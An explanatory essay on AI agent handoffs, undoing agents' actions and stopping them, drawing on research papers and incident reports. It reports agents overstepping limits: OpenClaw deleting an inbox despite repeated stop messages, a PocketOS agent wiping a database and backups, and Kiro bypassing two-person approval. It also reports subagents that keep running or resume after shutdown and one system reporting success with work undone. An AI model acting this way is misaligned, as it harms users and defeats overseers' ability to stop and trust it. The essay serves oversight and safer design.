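*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies handoffs that save money by having a cheap model start a task and an expensive one take over when the task gets difficult. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model picks an invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through before the second model takes over. The second model could then pay twice by starting the task again, or detect the payment and stop without sending the receipt.

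### Accepted choices, realised effects and open obligations

Deng and colleagues require the successor's remaining steps, written $\sigma$, to meet three conditions at once:

$$\text{Executable}(\sigma, s_t)\ \text{ and }\ \text{Preserves}(\sigma, F_t)\ \text{ and }\ \text{Completes}(\sigma, \mathcal{O}_t)$$

Here $t$ is the moment of the handoff. The steps must be executable from $s_t$, the state the first model left. They must preserve $F_t$, everything already settled, and complete $\mathcal{O}_t$, the open obligations. The settled part consists of accepted choices, $B_t$, and realised effects, $K_t$. An accepted choice is a decision the successor must follow, even if nobody has acted on it yet.

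Suppose Dana asks her agent to pay the dentist and claim the money back through her employer's insurance policy, not her private one. A new agent takes over after the payment.

| Symbol | Meaning | Dana's dental bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s_t$ | The state at the handoff | The dentist has the money; the insurer has nothing |
| $B_t$ | Accepted choices | Claim on the employer's policy |
| $K_t$ | Realised effects | The payment of $180 |
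| $\mathcal{O}_t$ | Open obligations | File the claim with the receipt, and check that it arrived |
| $\sigma$ | The remaining steps | Fill in the form, attach the receipt, submit, check the status |

Paying again or claiming on the private policy would violate the second condition, and telling Dana that the dentist is dealt with would violate the third. A handover record should list choices, effects and obligations separately because the successor has to follow the choices, avoid repeating the effects, and still act on the obligations.

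### Fixing the list before anyone makes a plan

Deng and colleagues propose a method that starts with a list of what is settled and what is owed. Software identifies what is settled from receipts, which are confirmations from the services involved. It finds what is owed by comparing the original request with what has happened so far. Fixed rules do this in structured environments, and a language model does it in conversational ones. The list is final before the successor proposes anything, because a successor that wrote its own list could forget the claim and leave it off without anyone noticing.

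The successor then plans everything that remains. Where possible, it works on an isolated copy of the environment, so it could submit a practice claim without the insurer receiving anything. Software turns the plan into a graph that shows which steps depend on which others and which obligation each step covers. The step "check the claim's status" refers to the claim number that the real submission returns, since the number from the practice run would be useless.

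Before the successor may change anything, software compares its whole plan with the list. Suppose the plan is to confirm that the dentist has the money and then tell Dana that everything is done. Both steps are harmless, so a guard that examines one action at a time would allow them. But neither step files the claim, so the software rejects the plan. Once a plan passes, the successor carries it out, and the claim counts as filed only when the insurer's system confirms it. If a step goes wrong during this work, the successor's turn ends. The method does not undo what has already happened, and another attempt needs a new list.

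Deng and colleagues prove that if the checks and confirmations are sound, any continuation the method returns satisfies everything on the list. The continuation satisfies the user's original request only if the list is complete.

### Accuracy, cost and six missed obligations

The method was tested in five simulated environments, with tasks such as changing airline bookings, serving retail customers and operating business software. The baseline was the expensive model doing every task alone.

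| First model and successor | Difference in average success rate | Cost relative to the successor alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini, then GPT-5.5 | +1.2 points | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.9 points | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.4 points | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.5 points | 44.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol | −5.0 points | 57.4% |

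For the first pair, the success rates were 70.8% with the handoff and 69.6% without. The method saved a lot of money with almost no loss of accuracy, unless the first model's work was poor. But these averages measure handoffs only indirectly, because with the first pair the expensive model took over in about 60% of tasks on average, and in only about 20% in two of the environments.

Another comparison is more useful for a handback, because every version starts from the same handoff points. It uses the first pair of models.

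| What the successor works with | Average success rate | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No list | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| The list, with checks on one step at a time | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| The list and a plan for all remaining work | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| The list, a full plan, and a check of that plan before any real change | 70.8% | $38.80 |

The list with step-by-step checks accounted for only about 3 points of the 12-point gain. Most of it came from making the successor plan all the remaining work and comparing that plan with the list. Dana's handover brief is such a list, so the agent should also ask what she plans to do and tell her if her plan leaves something out.

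Deng and colleagues then audited the lists. All 50 accepted choices they examined were correct, and the lists included 62 of the 68 required lasting changes (91%). The six missing changes were updates that the task implied without naming what to update. Later checks happened to block four of these cases. In the other two, the system reported success with work still undone.

The researchers acknowledge that fixing the list early can't recover an obligation that was never on it. If Dana had only said "deal with the dentist's bill", filing the claim would have been an implied obligation of this kind, and the successor could have passed every check without doing it.

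If Dana had 40 open obligations, a list that caught 91% of them would miss three or four. That rate may also be too favourable for a personal agent, because the audit counted only changes that software can recognise from its description of the available tools. Deng and colleagues note that these descriptions don't cover things disclosed in conversation. A mail service can confirm that the agent wrote to the landlord, but not that the message included a promise to decide about the parking space by Monday, so someone has to read the sent mail for promises.

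### What successors lose with different records

How much a successor loses depends partly on what it can reconstruct. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points, such as the first edit or the first test result, across 75 programming tasks. Every successor got the same files, along with either no further record, the complete log, a prose summary, or notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test evidence and remaining doubts.

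They call the extra work caused by a poor record "handoff debt". When the successor was the same model as its predecessor, it needed a median of 99 actions and tool results with the files alone, 41 with the complete log, 53 with the summary and 55 with the structured notes. It solved 46% of tasks with the files alone and 51% to 53% with a record. Two other successor models also saved effort with every kind of record. For two of the three models, however, the improvements in solved tasks from the summary and the structured notes could have been due to chance.

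Successors that had only the files had the most to rediscover when the first agent had failed a test and begun to respond. They could see the changed code but not what had failed or why the code had changed. Similarly, if Dana's mailbox showed an unsigned lease but not that the landlord had already refused an e-signature, she would probably try an e-signature first.

Programs can be run again, which helps a coding agent make up for poor notes. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, also tested tasks where the successor depends more on what it receives. Of their 1,039 tasks, 739 are invented continuations in which the successor has to respect a user's earlier choices, an operation already performed, or progress on a coding job. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

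| What the successor received | Requirements met, on average | Tasks with every requirement met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| End of the conversation, word for word | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured record of facts, commitments, actions and remaining work | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct state to aim for | 98.3% | 85.3% |

Even with the full history, the model met every requirement in only 58% of tasks. Supplying the correct state raised this to 85%. Some gap was unavoidable because the correct state reveals much of the answer, but the result still suggests that a model can have all the records without knowing the current state of the work.

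The prose summary did slightly worse than keeping the end of the conversation. Some summaries were cut off to fit the length limit, but the structured record still led by about three points on tasks where this didn't happen. KC and Budathoki found little difference between prose and structured notes, perhaps because the successors in their tests could inspect the code whenever the notes were inadequate.

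The case for structured records remains unsettled. When Li and colleagues also required one field of the successor's report to match an order's status, five of the six models completed fewer tasks when given the structured record than when given the end of the conversation. For four of those five, the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 also generated the candidate tasks and helped screen them, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

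Li and colleagues looked separately at 19 tasks in which the record clearly stated that someone had already changed a delivery address. In 114 continuations with the structured record, two models each repeated the change once. Repeating an address change does no harm, but a repeated payment would. Recording "already paid" therefore makes a second payment less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a successor still has to check with the receiving service before paying.

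A handoff can also lose limits on what the successor may do. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests how rewording at a handoff can weaken a fixed restriction, as when a summary turns an order to stop into a caveat. Dana's "only if he replaces the windows" might reach a new agent as "would like new windows". *Facts Without Rules* (2026) examines whether handoff summaries keep sensitive facts but lose the rules for using them. A successor might inherit Dana's salary without her instruction to give it only to the insurer.

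Organisations face a version of this problem when they change AI suppliers. *Owned AI* (Zinner, 2026) draws on a small in-house exercise of eighty successor runs at the research site Future Shock. The exercise is weak evidence about how often handoffs fail, but the briefing usefully distinguishes keeping finished documents from keeping the reasons, corrections and approvals behind them. If Dana inherits the signed contract for her internet service but not the agent's reason for rejecting a cheaper one, she may switch to the cheaper one and learn the reason only afterwards.

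### When to undo instead of finish

All of these tests assume that somebody still wants the work finished. An older idea from databases covers the case where nobody does. Long transactions can tie up a database and delay everyone else's work, so *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga. Either every transaction in the sequence succeeds, or the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the part already done.

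*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. Its software logs each action and pairs it with one that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", using a language model to find the reversal if needed. If a later step fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the software reverses the completed steps, starting with the latest. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the researchers made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the software did this in two of three runs and an ordinary agent in none. With GPT-5.4, neither succeeded in any of three runs. These are too few runs to rank the methods, but both failed to undo the two bookings in most of them.

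A compensation is also a new action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it can fail and might not reverse every consequence. Microsoft's developer guide *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends steps that software can safely repeat if the compensation fails partway through.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classes actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for the last class. Dana can move money back from her own savings account. She can cancel a plane ticket but may lose a fee. She can't take back an acceptance the landlord has already read. The software by Perera and colleagues would handle that email badly, because it treats an action as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation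 for it. They call this a simplifying assumption, but it would be dangerous in a personal agent.

Few researchers have worked on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), the survey of 435 works that Bronsdon cites, found that only 27 offered any way to roll something back.

Completing the work is better than compensation (reversing the finished steps) as long as the user still wants the result and can get it. Dana wants her insurance money, so nobody should reverse the payment to the dentist. Compensation is necessary if she no longer wants the lease, or if the rest of a plan has become impossible and the finished part is useless without it.

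The best action to undo may be one the user took rather than one the agent took. In the earlier example, Dana bought a ticket for $430 and the subagent then bought another for $390. Suppose either can be cancelled for $100. A saga would reverse the subagent's purchase, so Dana would pay $530 in total. If she cancelled her own ticket instead, she would pay $490. Software that can only reverse the agent's actions would not offer her the cheaper option.

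Sometimes every option open to an agent involves a loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's software then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should let the user make this choice before it stops, and should provide a short summary of what it has completed, what it has reversed, what is pending and what is irreversible.

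They also suspect, but have not tested, that easy, reliable undoing would tempt developers to let agents guess more often. This possibility is a good reason to list reversed mistakes in the handover brief. Otherwise, Dana may never learn that her agent twice booked and cancelled the wrong flight.

### When the successor is the user

The three types of record should be as useful to Dana as to a model, because she also needs to know what she has already decided, what she must not repeat and what is left to do. The success rates are much harder to apply to her, because the successor in these experiments read whatever it received and began at once, usually with a single task. People read more selectively, and one participant in *Passing the Baton* (2026), a study of shift handovers in cybersecurity teams, described how colleagues start to ignore older reports after a few days as more pile up.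 A short list that the agent keeps current would probably serve Dana better than a monthly series of reports.

Software also can't withhold permission from Dana until her plan passes a check, as it does with a successor model, because it is her bank account. The agent can warn her that she has forgotten the claim, and then she may do as she likes.

The largest difference concerns accepted choices. Deng and colleagues state that their method preserves earlier commitments without assessing whether they are still desirable. That is reasonable for a model, which should not pay a different invoice from the one the user confirmed, and a successor that reopened a choice would have failed these tests. Dana, however, may want to reopen a choice, especially one she approved months ago with a single tap or one the agent made for her.

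The condition can accommodate this with a small change. Let $D$ be the accepted choices that Dana wants to reopen:

$$\text{Executable}(\sigma, s_t)\ \text{ and }\ \text{Preserves}(\sigma, B_t\setminus D, K_t)\ \text{ and }\ \text{Completes}(\sigma, \mathcal{O}'_t)$$

$B_t\setminus D$ means the accepted choices without the reopened ones, and $\mathcal{O}'_t$ is the new list of obligations. The realised effects, $K_t$, stay because a payment or an email has still happened even if she regrets it. She can ask for a refund or withdraw from an arrangement, but each is a further step with its own drawbacks.

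If Dana reopens the lease decision, "sign by Friday" comes off the list, and she instead has to call the landlord, find out what withdrawing would cost and look for another flat. The agent should therefore ask her which choices she wants to reopen before it finalizes the list. It only needs to ask about choices that she can still change and that affect a remaining task. The lease qualifies until she signs it. The choice of insurance policy also qualifies until she files the claim, but most people would have little reason to reconsider it.

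## Incidents with deployed agents: failed stops and access that outlives its purpose

In the takeover tests, the first agent had always stopped before its successor began. Incident reports show that agents in real products sometimes keep working after a user tells them to stop, or keep some of their access after being switched off. Technical documents describe how each system is supposed to stop, and that design often explains the failures.

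### What 695 incident reports can show

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) studied failures between people and AI agents in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. The collections held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched them for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255 that involved no real agent, caused no actual failure, or did not arise between an agent and a person.

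That left 695 incidents. The search missed some, since 23 of 280 records sampled from the rest also qualified. At that rate, the full collections would contain about 230 more.

Two of the researchers worked out 12 failure modes from the incidents themselves, revising the definitions more than sixteen times. They also coded each incident by autonomy. It was low if the user took part in everything the agent contributed, and high if the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or watched. To check their consistency, both coded the same 139 incidents independently, and they agreed well. Five of the modes bear on a handback:

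| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited visibility: users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to prevent | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or take over doesn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair: users can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
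| Overextended authority: permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |

The rows overlap because one incident can fall under several modes. Wang and colleagues warn that the counts cover only what people reported and do not measure how often agents fail. Stop buttons that work rarely make the news, and companies seldom publish failures they catch internally. High-autonomy incidents also come mostly from recent years, so comparing the two columns partly means comparing older products with newer ones.

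The study also defines agents broadly. Several of the failed interventions at low autonomy involve chatbots, such as a companion app that continued its sexual advances after users rejected them. The 17 at high autonomy are closer to Dana's situation, although one involves a telecommunications company's bot that kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it. The study has no category for cases where an agent hands a user's affairs back as planned.

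Its most useful observation is that people generally regained control from outside the interaction, through an administrator or a second device. In one case, a smart speaker was playing music at 2 a.m. and its owner could not stop it from his phone, so the police entered the flat and unplugged the speaker.

### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known failed stop happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and gave it instructions by chat from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her February 2026 account and describes her screenshots.

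The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for some time. Yue then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost that instruction, much as a summary could lose Dana's condition about the windows.

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. In the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. One was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep, and a comment in another included an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini. She stopped the agent by killing the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment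 director*.

The software probably did not recognise her messages as stop commands. Commenters told her afterwards that OpenClaw had a built-in response to a plain "stop". A test version numbered 24 February, the day after her post, added phrases including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages as triggers. The timing and wording fit this explanation but don't prove it.

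If the software doesn't recognise a message as a command, it passes the message to the model as ordinary text. According to the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the model by default receives such a message only after the current tool calls have finished. A tool call that loops until the inbox is empty would therefore finish before the model received "Stop". The February version may have handled messages differently. Either way, the model still has to read the message and act on it.

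A stop phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Stop, you're deleting my mail" may not match. Someone in a panic is also unlikely to remember a list of accepted phrases. A button that bypasses the model would be more reliable.

Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The command in the screenshot moves messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover some.

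Afterwards the agent acknowledged what it had done and added Yue's rule to its long-term memory file, which survives compaction. The rule is now harder to lose, but the agent still isn't forced to follow it. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. Letting the agent read Yue's mailbox but not delete anything would have protected her email even after the agent lost her instruction.

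Yue called it a "rookie mistake". In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), the researcher Kate Crawford asks how anyone can safely delegate to such agents if a Meta safety director had this trouble. She also criticises companies that blame the algorithm when something goes wrong, and wants audits that trace who was responsible. For Dana, the more immediate lesson is that she should test a way to stop her agent before she needs it.

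### Pausing, cancelling, taking over and removing access

Products offer several controls that a worried user could take for the same thing.

| Control | What it ends | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Further steps, until someone resumes the work | The agent's access, and actions it has already sent to another service |
| Cancel a task | The rest of that task | Later runs on the same schedule, and other tasks |
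| Take over the screen | The agent's use of that window | Work in other windows or through other tools |
| Remove access | New use of an account, sometimes after a delay | The agent itself, its copies of data, and payments the bank makes on its own |

Cancelling also takes time. *Background execution*, a page in the documentation for Genkit, an open-source framework for building agents, describes the stages. A background task's status is "pending" while it runs and changes to "aborting" when the user aborts it. The status becomes "aborted" only after the program doing the work notices the change and stops. If Dana's screen said "stopped" as soon as she pressed the button, the task would still be running.

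A task can also become "expired", which means that the server has not received its regular signal recently. Dana then knows only that the server has lost track of the task. The task may have crashed, or it may have bought a ticket just before the signal stopped. Closing the browser does not stop a background task, because background tasks are designed to keep running after the user leaves.

An aborted task in Genkit keeps its state up to the last completed round of tool calls, and the user can resume it without repeating those calls. But a resumed task could repeat an action that was still in progress when the abort arrived. Suppose the subagent has sent the airline an order for Dana's ticket, and the abort arrives before the airline's confirmation. The saved state may end just before the purchase, so the resumed task could order a second ticket.

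A similar problem exists in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools. TinyFish's *Practitioner's Corner* reports that the protocol's experimental feature for long tasks has statuses for cancelled tasks and tasks that need a person's input. But the client learns a task's ID only from the first reply. If that reply is lost, the client can't check on the task, and trying again may create a duplicate.

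### Schedules and subagents that start again

Killing the processes worked for Yue because she wanted to stop something in progress, but it would not have removed a scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the scheduler runs outside the model and stores its jobs in a database, so they survive a restart. A user can disable a job, which keeps it for later, or remove it.

In Hermes Agent, too, stopping a run in progress leaves the job's schedule unchanged, according to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*. If Dana's agent were paying her rent from its own schedule, she could stop December's payment and still have January's go through.

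When an agent runs in the cloud, the user may have no machine to shut down. Anthropic says that cloud tasks scheduled through Claude Code run even when the user's computer is off. The user then depends entirely on the provider's controls.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes a `/stop` command that cancels the work in a chat, clears its queue and cancels the active subagents below it. The command also reports how many subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, which Dana needs to know. However, when the main agent finishes or runs out of time, its subagents keep running.

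After a restart, OpenClaw automatically resumes subagents that the shutdown recently interrupted, even if someone forced the software to quit. This helps after a power cut, but a user who pulled the plug to stop a subagent could restart it by switching the computer back on. OpenClaw tries to send a notice that the work has resumed, and it stops resuming a subagent that repeatedly gets stuck. In Cloudflare's framework for developers, a forced stop ends a subagent immediately but keeps its stored data, and the next call to that subagent starts it again.

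The software can't easily tell a crash from a deliberate shutdown unless the user has recorded the decision somewhere that survives both. So Dana should cancel the fare watch and check that it is gone before she turns anything off.

### Why access can outlast its removal

When Dana connects her agent to her mail, she usually doesn't give it her password. Many services instead use a standard called OAuth. After she approves the connection, the mail provider's authorization server gives the agent's software an access token, a credential that lets it act in her account until the token expires or the provider revokes it. The software often also gets a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens.

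*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how software can give up these tokens by sending them to the authorization server, which invalidates them. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens and recommends that they support revoking access tokens. Users can also withdraw their approval directly with the provider. If the agent is misbehaving, this is the better route for Dana because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

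The authorization server is supposed to invalidate a token at once, but the change may reach some of the provider's computers later than others. Some services check with the server every time the agent presents a token. The delay can be longer with services that accept self-contained tokens, which carry their permissions, expiry time and digital signature, so the service can check them without contacting the server.

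As API Evangelist (2026) explains, a valid signature proves who issued the token and that nobody has changed it. It does not prove that the issuer still wants others to accept it. Unless the service consults some fresher record, a self-contained token works until it expires, even if the provider has disabled the account in the meantime. For such a token,

$$\text{time left after revocation}=\text{token's lifetime}-\text{token's age}$$

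Suppose access tokens for Dana's mail last an hour. The agent obtained one at 8:50, and Dana removes its access at 9:00. The agent can still read her mail until 9:50, and can also send mail if the token allows it. If she removed access at a random time, the agent could keep using its token for 30 minutes on average. Five-minute tokens would reduce that to two and a half minutes, but the agent would have to renew them much more often.

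The refresh token matters more over time, because an agent that keeps it can go on getting new access tokens. Revoking the refresh token prevents this. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that the server then also invalidate all access tokens based on the same approval, if it can.

If the subagent has its own, separately approved connection to the airline, disconnecting the main agent from Dana's mail won't affect it. OAuth also doesn't cover a saved card or a website where the agent signed in with her password. For those, she may have to delete the card, end the open sessions and change the password.

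### Permissions nobody reviewed

Several of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected began with access broader than its purpose. In one, a coding agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a token created for managing internet domains. The token also allowed its holder to delete live data, and the agent used it to delete the company's database and backups in about nine seconds.

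At Amazon, the coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when assigned to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but the engineer's status let the agent bypass this rule. It deleted and recreated a computing environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

Removing access doesn't delete existing copies, either. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 software repositories after their owners had made them private.

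Ending all access with one request would be easier for the user, and *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes something close to this. An authorised security tool or sign-in provider could ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's refresh tokens, and the server would issue no new ones until the user signed in again. Revoking access tokens would remain optional because self-contained ones are hard to revoke.

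The server's first reply would mean only that the process had begun, so Parecki suggests an optional second message when it is complete. The draft, which was due to expire on 29 August 2026, is meant for cases such as a security breach or an employee's dismissal, not for personal agents. Using it to cut off her agent's access would also sign Dana out on her own devices, and each of her banks, shops and mail providers would have to support it.

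Services could revoke an agent's access more precisely if agents had their own identities. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* mentions existing proposals for agent IDs and for "authenticated delegation", in which a service can verify whose authority an agent is using. If the airline could distinguish Dana from her subagent, it could refuse the subagent's purchases and still accept hers. At Amazon, a rule that treated the agent as separate from the engineer could have kept the second approval in place. These schemes only identify who is acting, so services would still need a fast way to learn that the permission has ended.

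### An order of withdrawal for Dana

The order in which Dana removes these things matters. In a planned handback, she could proceed as follows.

1. Pause every schedule and trigger. Otherwise a new job may start while she is cancelling an old one. OpenClaw's session-wide abort cancels waiting work before running work for the same reason.
2. Cancel the subagents and running tasks, starting with the fare watch because it can spend money. She should do this while the main agent is still available to report any that failed to stop, and wait until each task has actually ended.
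3. Check the airline, the bank and the sent mail for in-flight actions. The agent can still look up a booking number at this point.
4. Remove every permission to send, buy or change anything, including the subagents' separate connections. She should do this in each account herself. She also tells the landlord, who could otherwise still rely on the agent's apparent authority.
5. Read the handover brief, answer the agent's questions about it and save the record. The agent needs to be able to read her mail and files for this, but it no longer needs to act.
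6. Delete the paused schedules, remove the remaining access and end open sessions. A schedule that she only paused could start again if she reactivated the service.
7. Check the accounts again once the longest-lived access token has expired. Any new activity means that she has missed a connection.

This order is based on how the systems work, and no trial supports it. Its weakness is that the agent could still misuse its access until step 4. If Dana already suspects something is wrong, she should first stop the agent from outside and cut off its ability to spend money or send messages. She may then have to reconstruct what it was doing, but that is better than letting it continue while she works through the steps.

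### Stop now, or finish the current step?

Designers disagree about what a Stop button should do. An immediate stop is simple, and the user doesn't have to trust the agent's judgement about what still needs finishing. A short wind-down lets the agent complete an action that would be worse left half done. If the agent has paid for a flight but not entered the passenger's name, a few more seconds may save the user a long phone call.

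Yue's case strongly supports stopping an agent immediately. An agent that has misunderstood its task will also misunderstand what counts as finishing it, and Yue's agent might have treated the rest of the inbox as the current step. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so even a ten-second wind-down would have been too long. Reversing completed steps during the wind-down can also fail.

The choice depends on why the user is stopping. Let $p$ be the chance that an immediate stop interrupts something important, and $h$ the cost of sorting that out. Let $s$ be the chance that the agent is doing harm, $d$ the damage per minute, and $w$ the length of the wind-down in minutes. If the wind-down reliably prevents half-done actions, it is worthwhile when

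$$p\,h>s\,d\,w$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance of interrupting a purchase, which would cost Dana $100 to sort out. The left side is then $5. Suppose also that a misbehaving agent does $50 of damage a minute and the wind-down lasts one minute. The wind-down is then worthwhile only if the chance of misbehaviour is below 10%. Dana might put that chance at 1% in a planned handback, but it is probably well above half when she is shouting at her phone to stop the agent.

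This suggests two separate controls. "Finish up" would let the agent complete and record what it has begun, within a firm time limit and without starting new work. "Stop now" would immediately block every further action except reporting. "Stop now" should be more prominent, since people need it when they have the least time to read.

Engineers already send a program a signal asking it to shut down, then force it to stop if it doesn't. OpenClaw's documentation on scheduled tasks recommends this, and its example allows 60 seconds between the two steps. A car's minimal risk manoeuvre also takes time, but it has a defined end, when the car is stationary. Wind-downs for personal agents need an equally clear end that doesn't depend on the agent deciding it has finished.

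Even an immediate stop can't recall an order that has reached the airline, and a restart may bring a subagent back. But it does reliably limit how much worse the agent can make the problem, as long as software outside the model enforces the stop.

### Should the law require these controls?

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* draws on an analysis of 22 agent systems to propose that regulators require controls for interrupting an agent and taking over its work. Many developers already include such controls because they make products easier to use. A legal requirement would prevent developers from dropping them for convenience or after a test in which users clicked less. Interface regulation has precedents, such as the unsubscribe button that several countries require in marketing emails.

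The paper also recommends that regulators begin with features that developers have little incentive to build. By that standard, listing the subagents still running after a stop and the date when the agent's last token expires is more urgent than providing a visible Stop button. Departing users need this information, but few customers choose an agent for it, so providers gain little from supplying it.

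Requiring a stop button doesn't ensure that it works. Yue had a chat window and apparently a stop word, but she didn't know the word. Gemini Spark had two Stop buttons, and one left the task running. Under the proposal, public institutes and independent evaluators would therefore check that a control behaves as expected.

Wang and colleagues suggest tests that keep the model and the task the same and vary how the product is set up. For a personal agent, an evaluator could start a mass deletion in a dummy inbox, press Stop, and count the emails that disappear afterwards. The evaluator could then restart the software to see whether the deletion resumes, and try the old access token an hour later.
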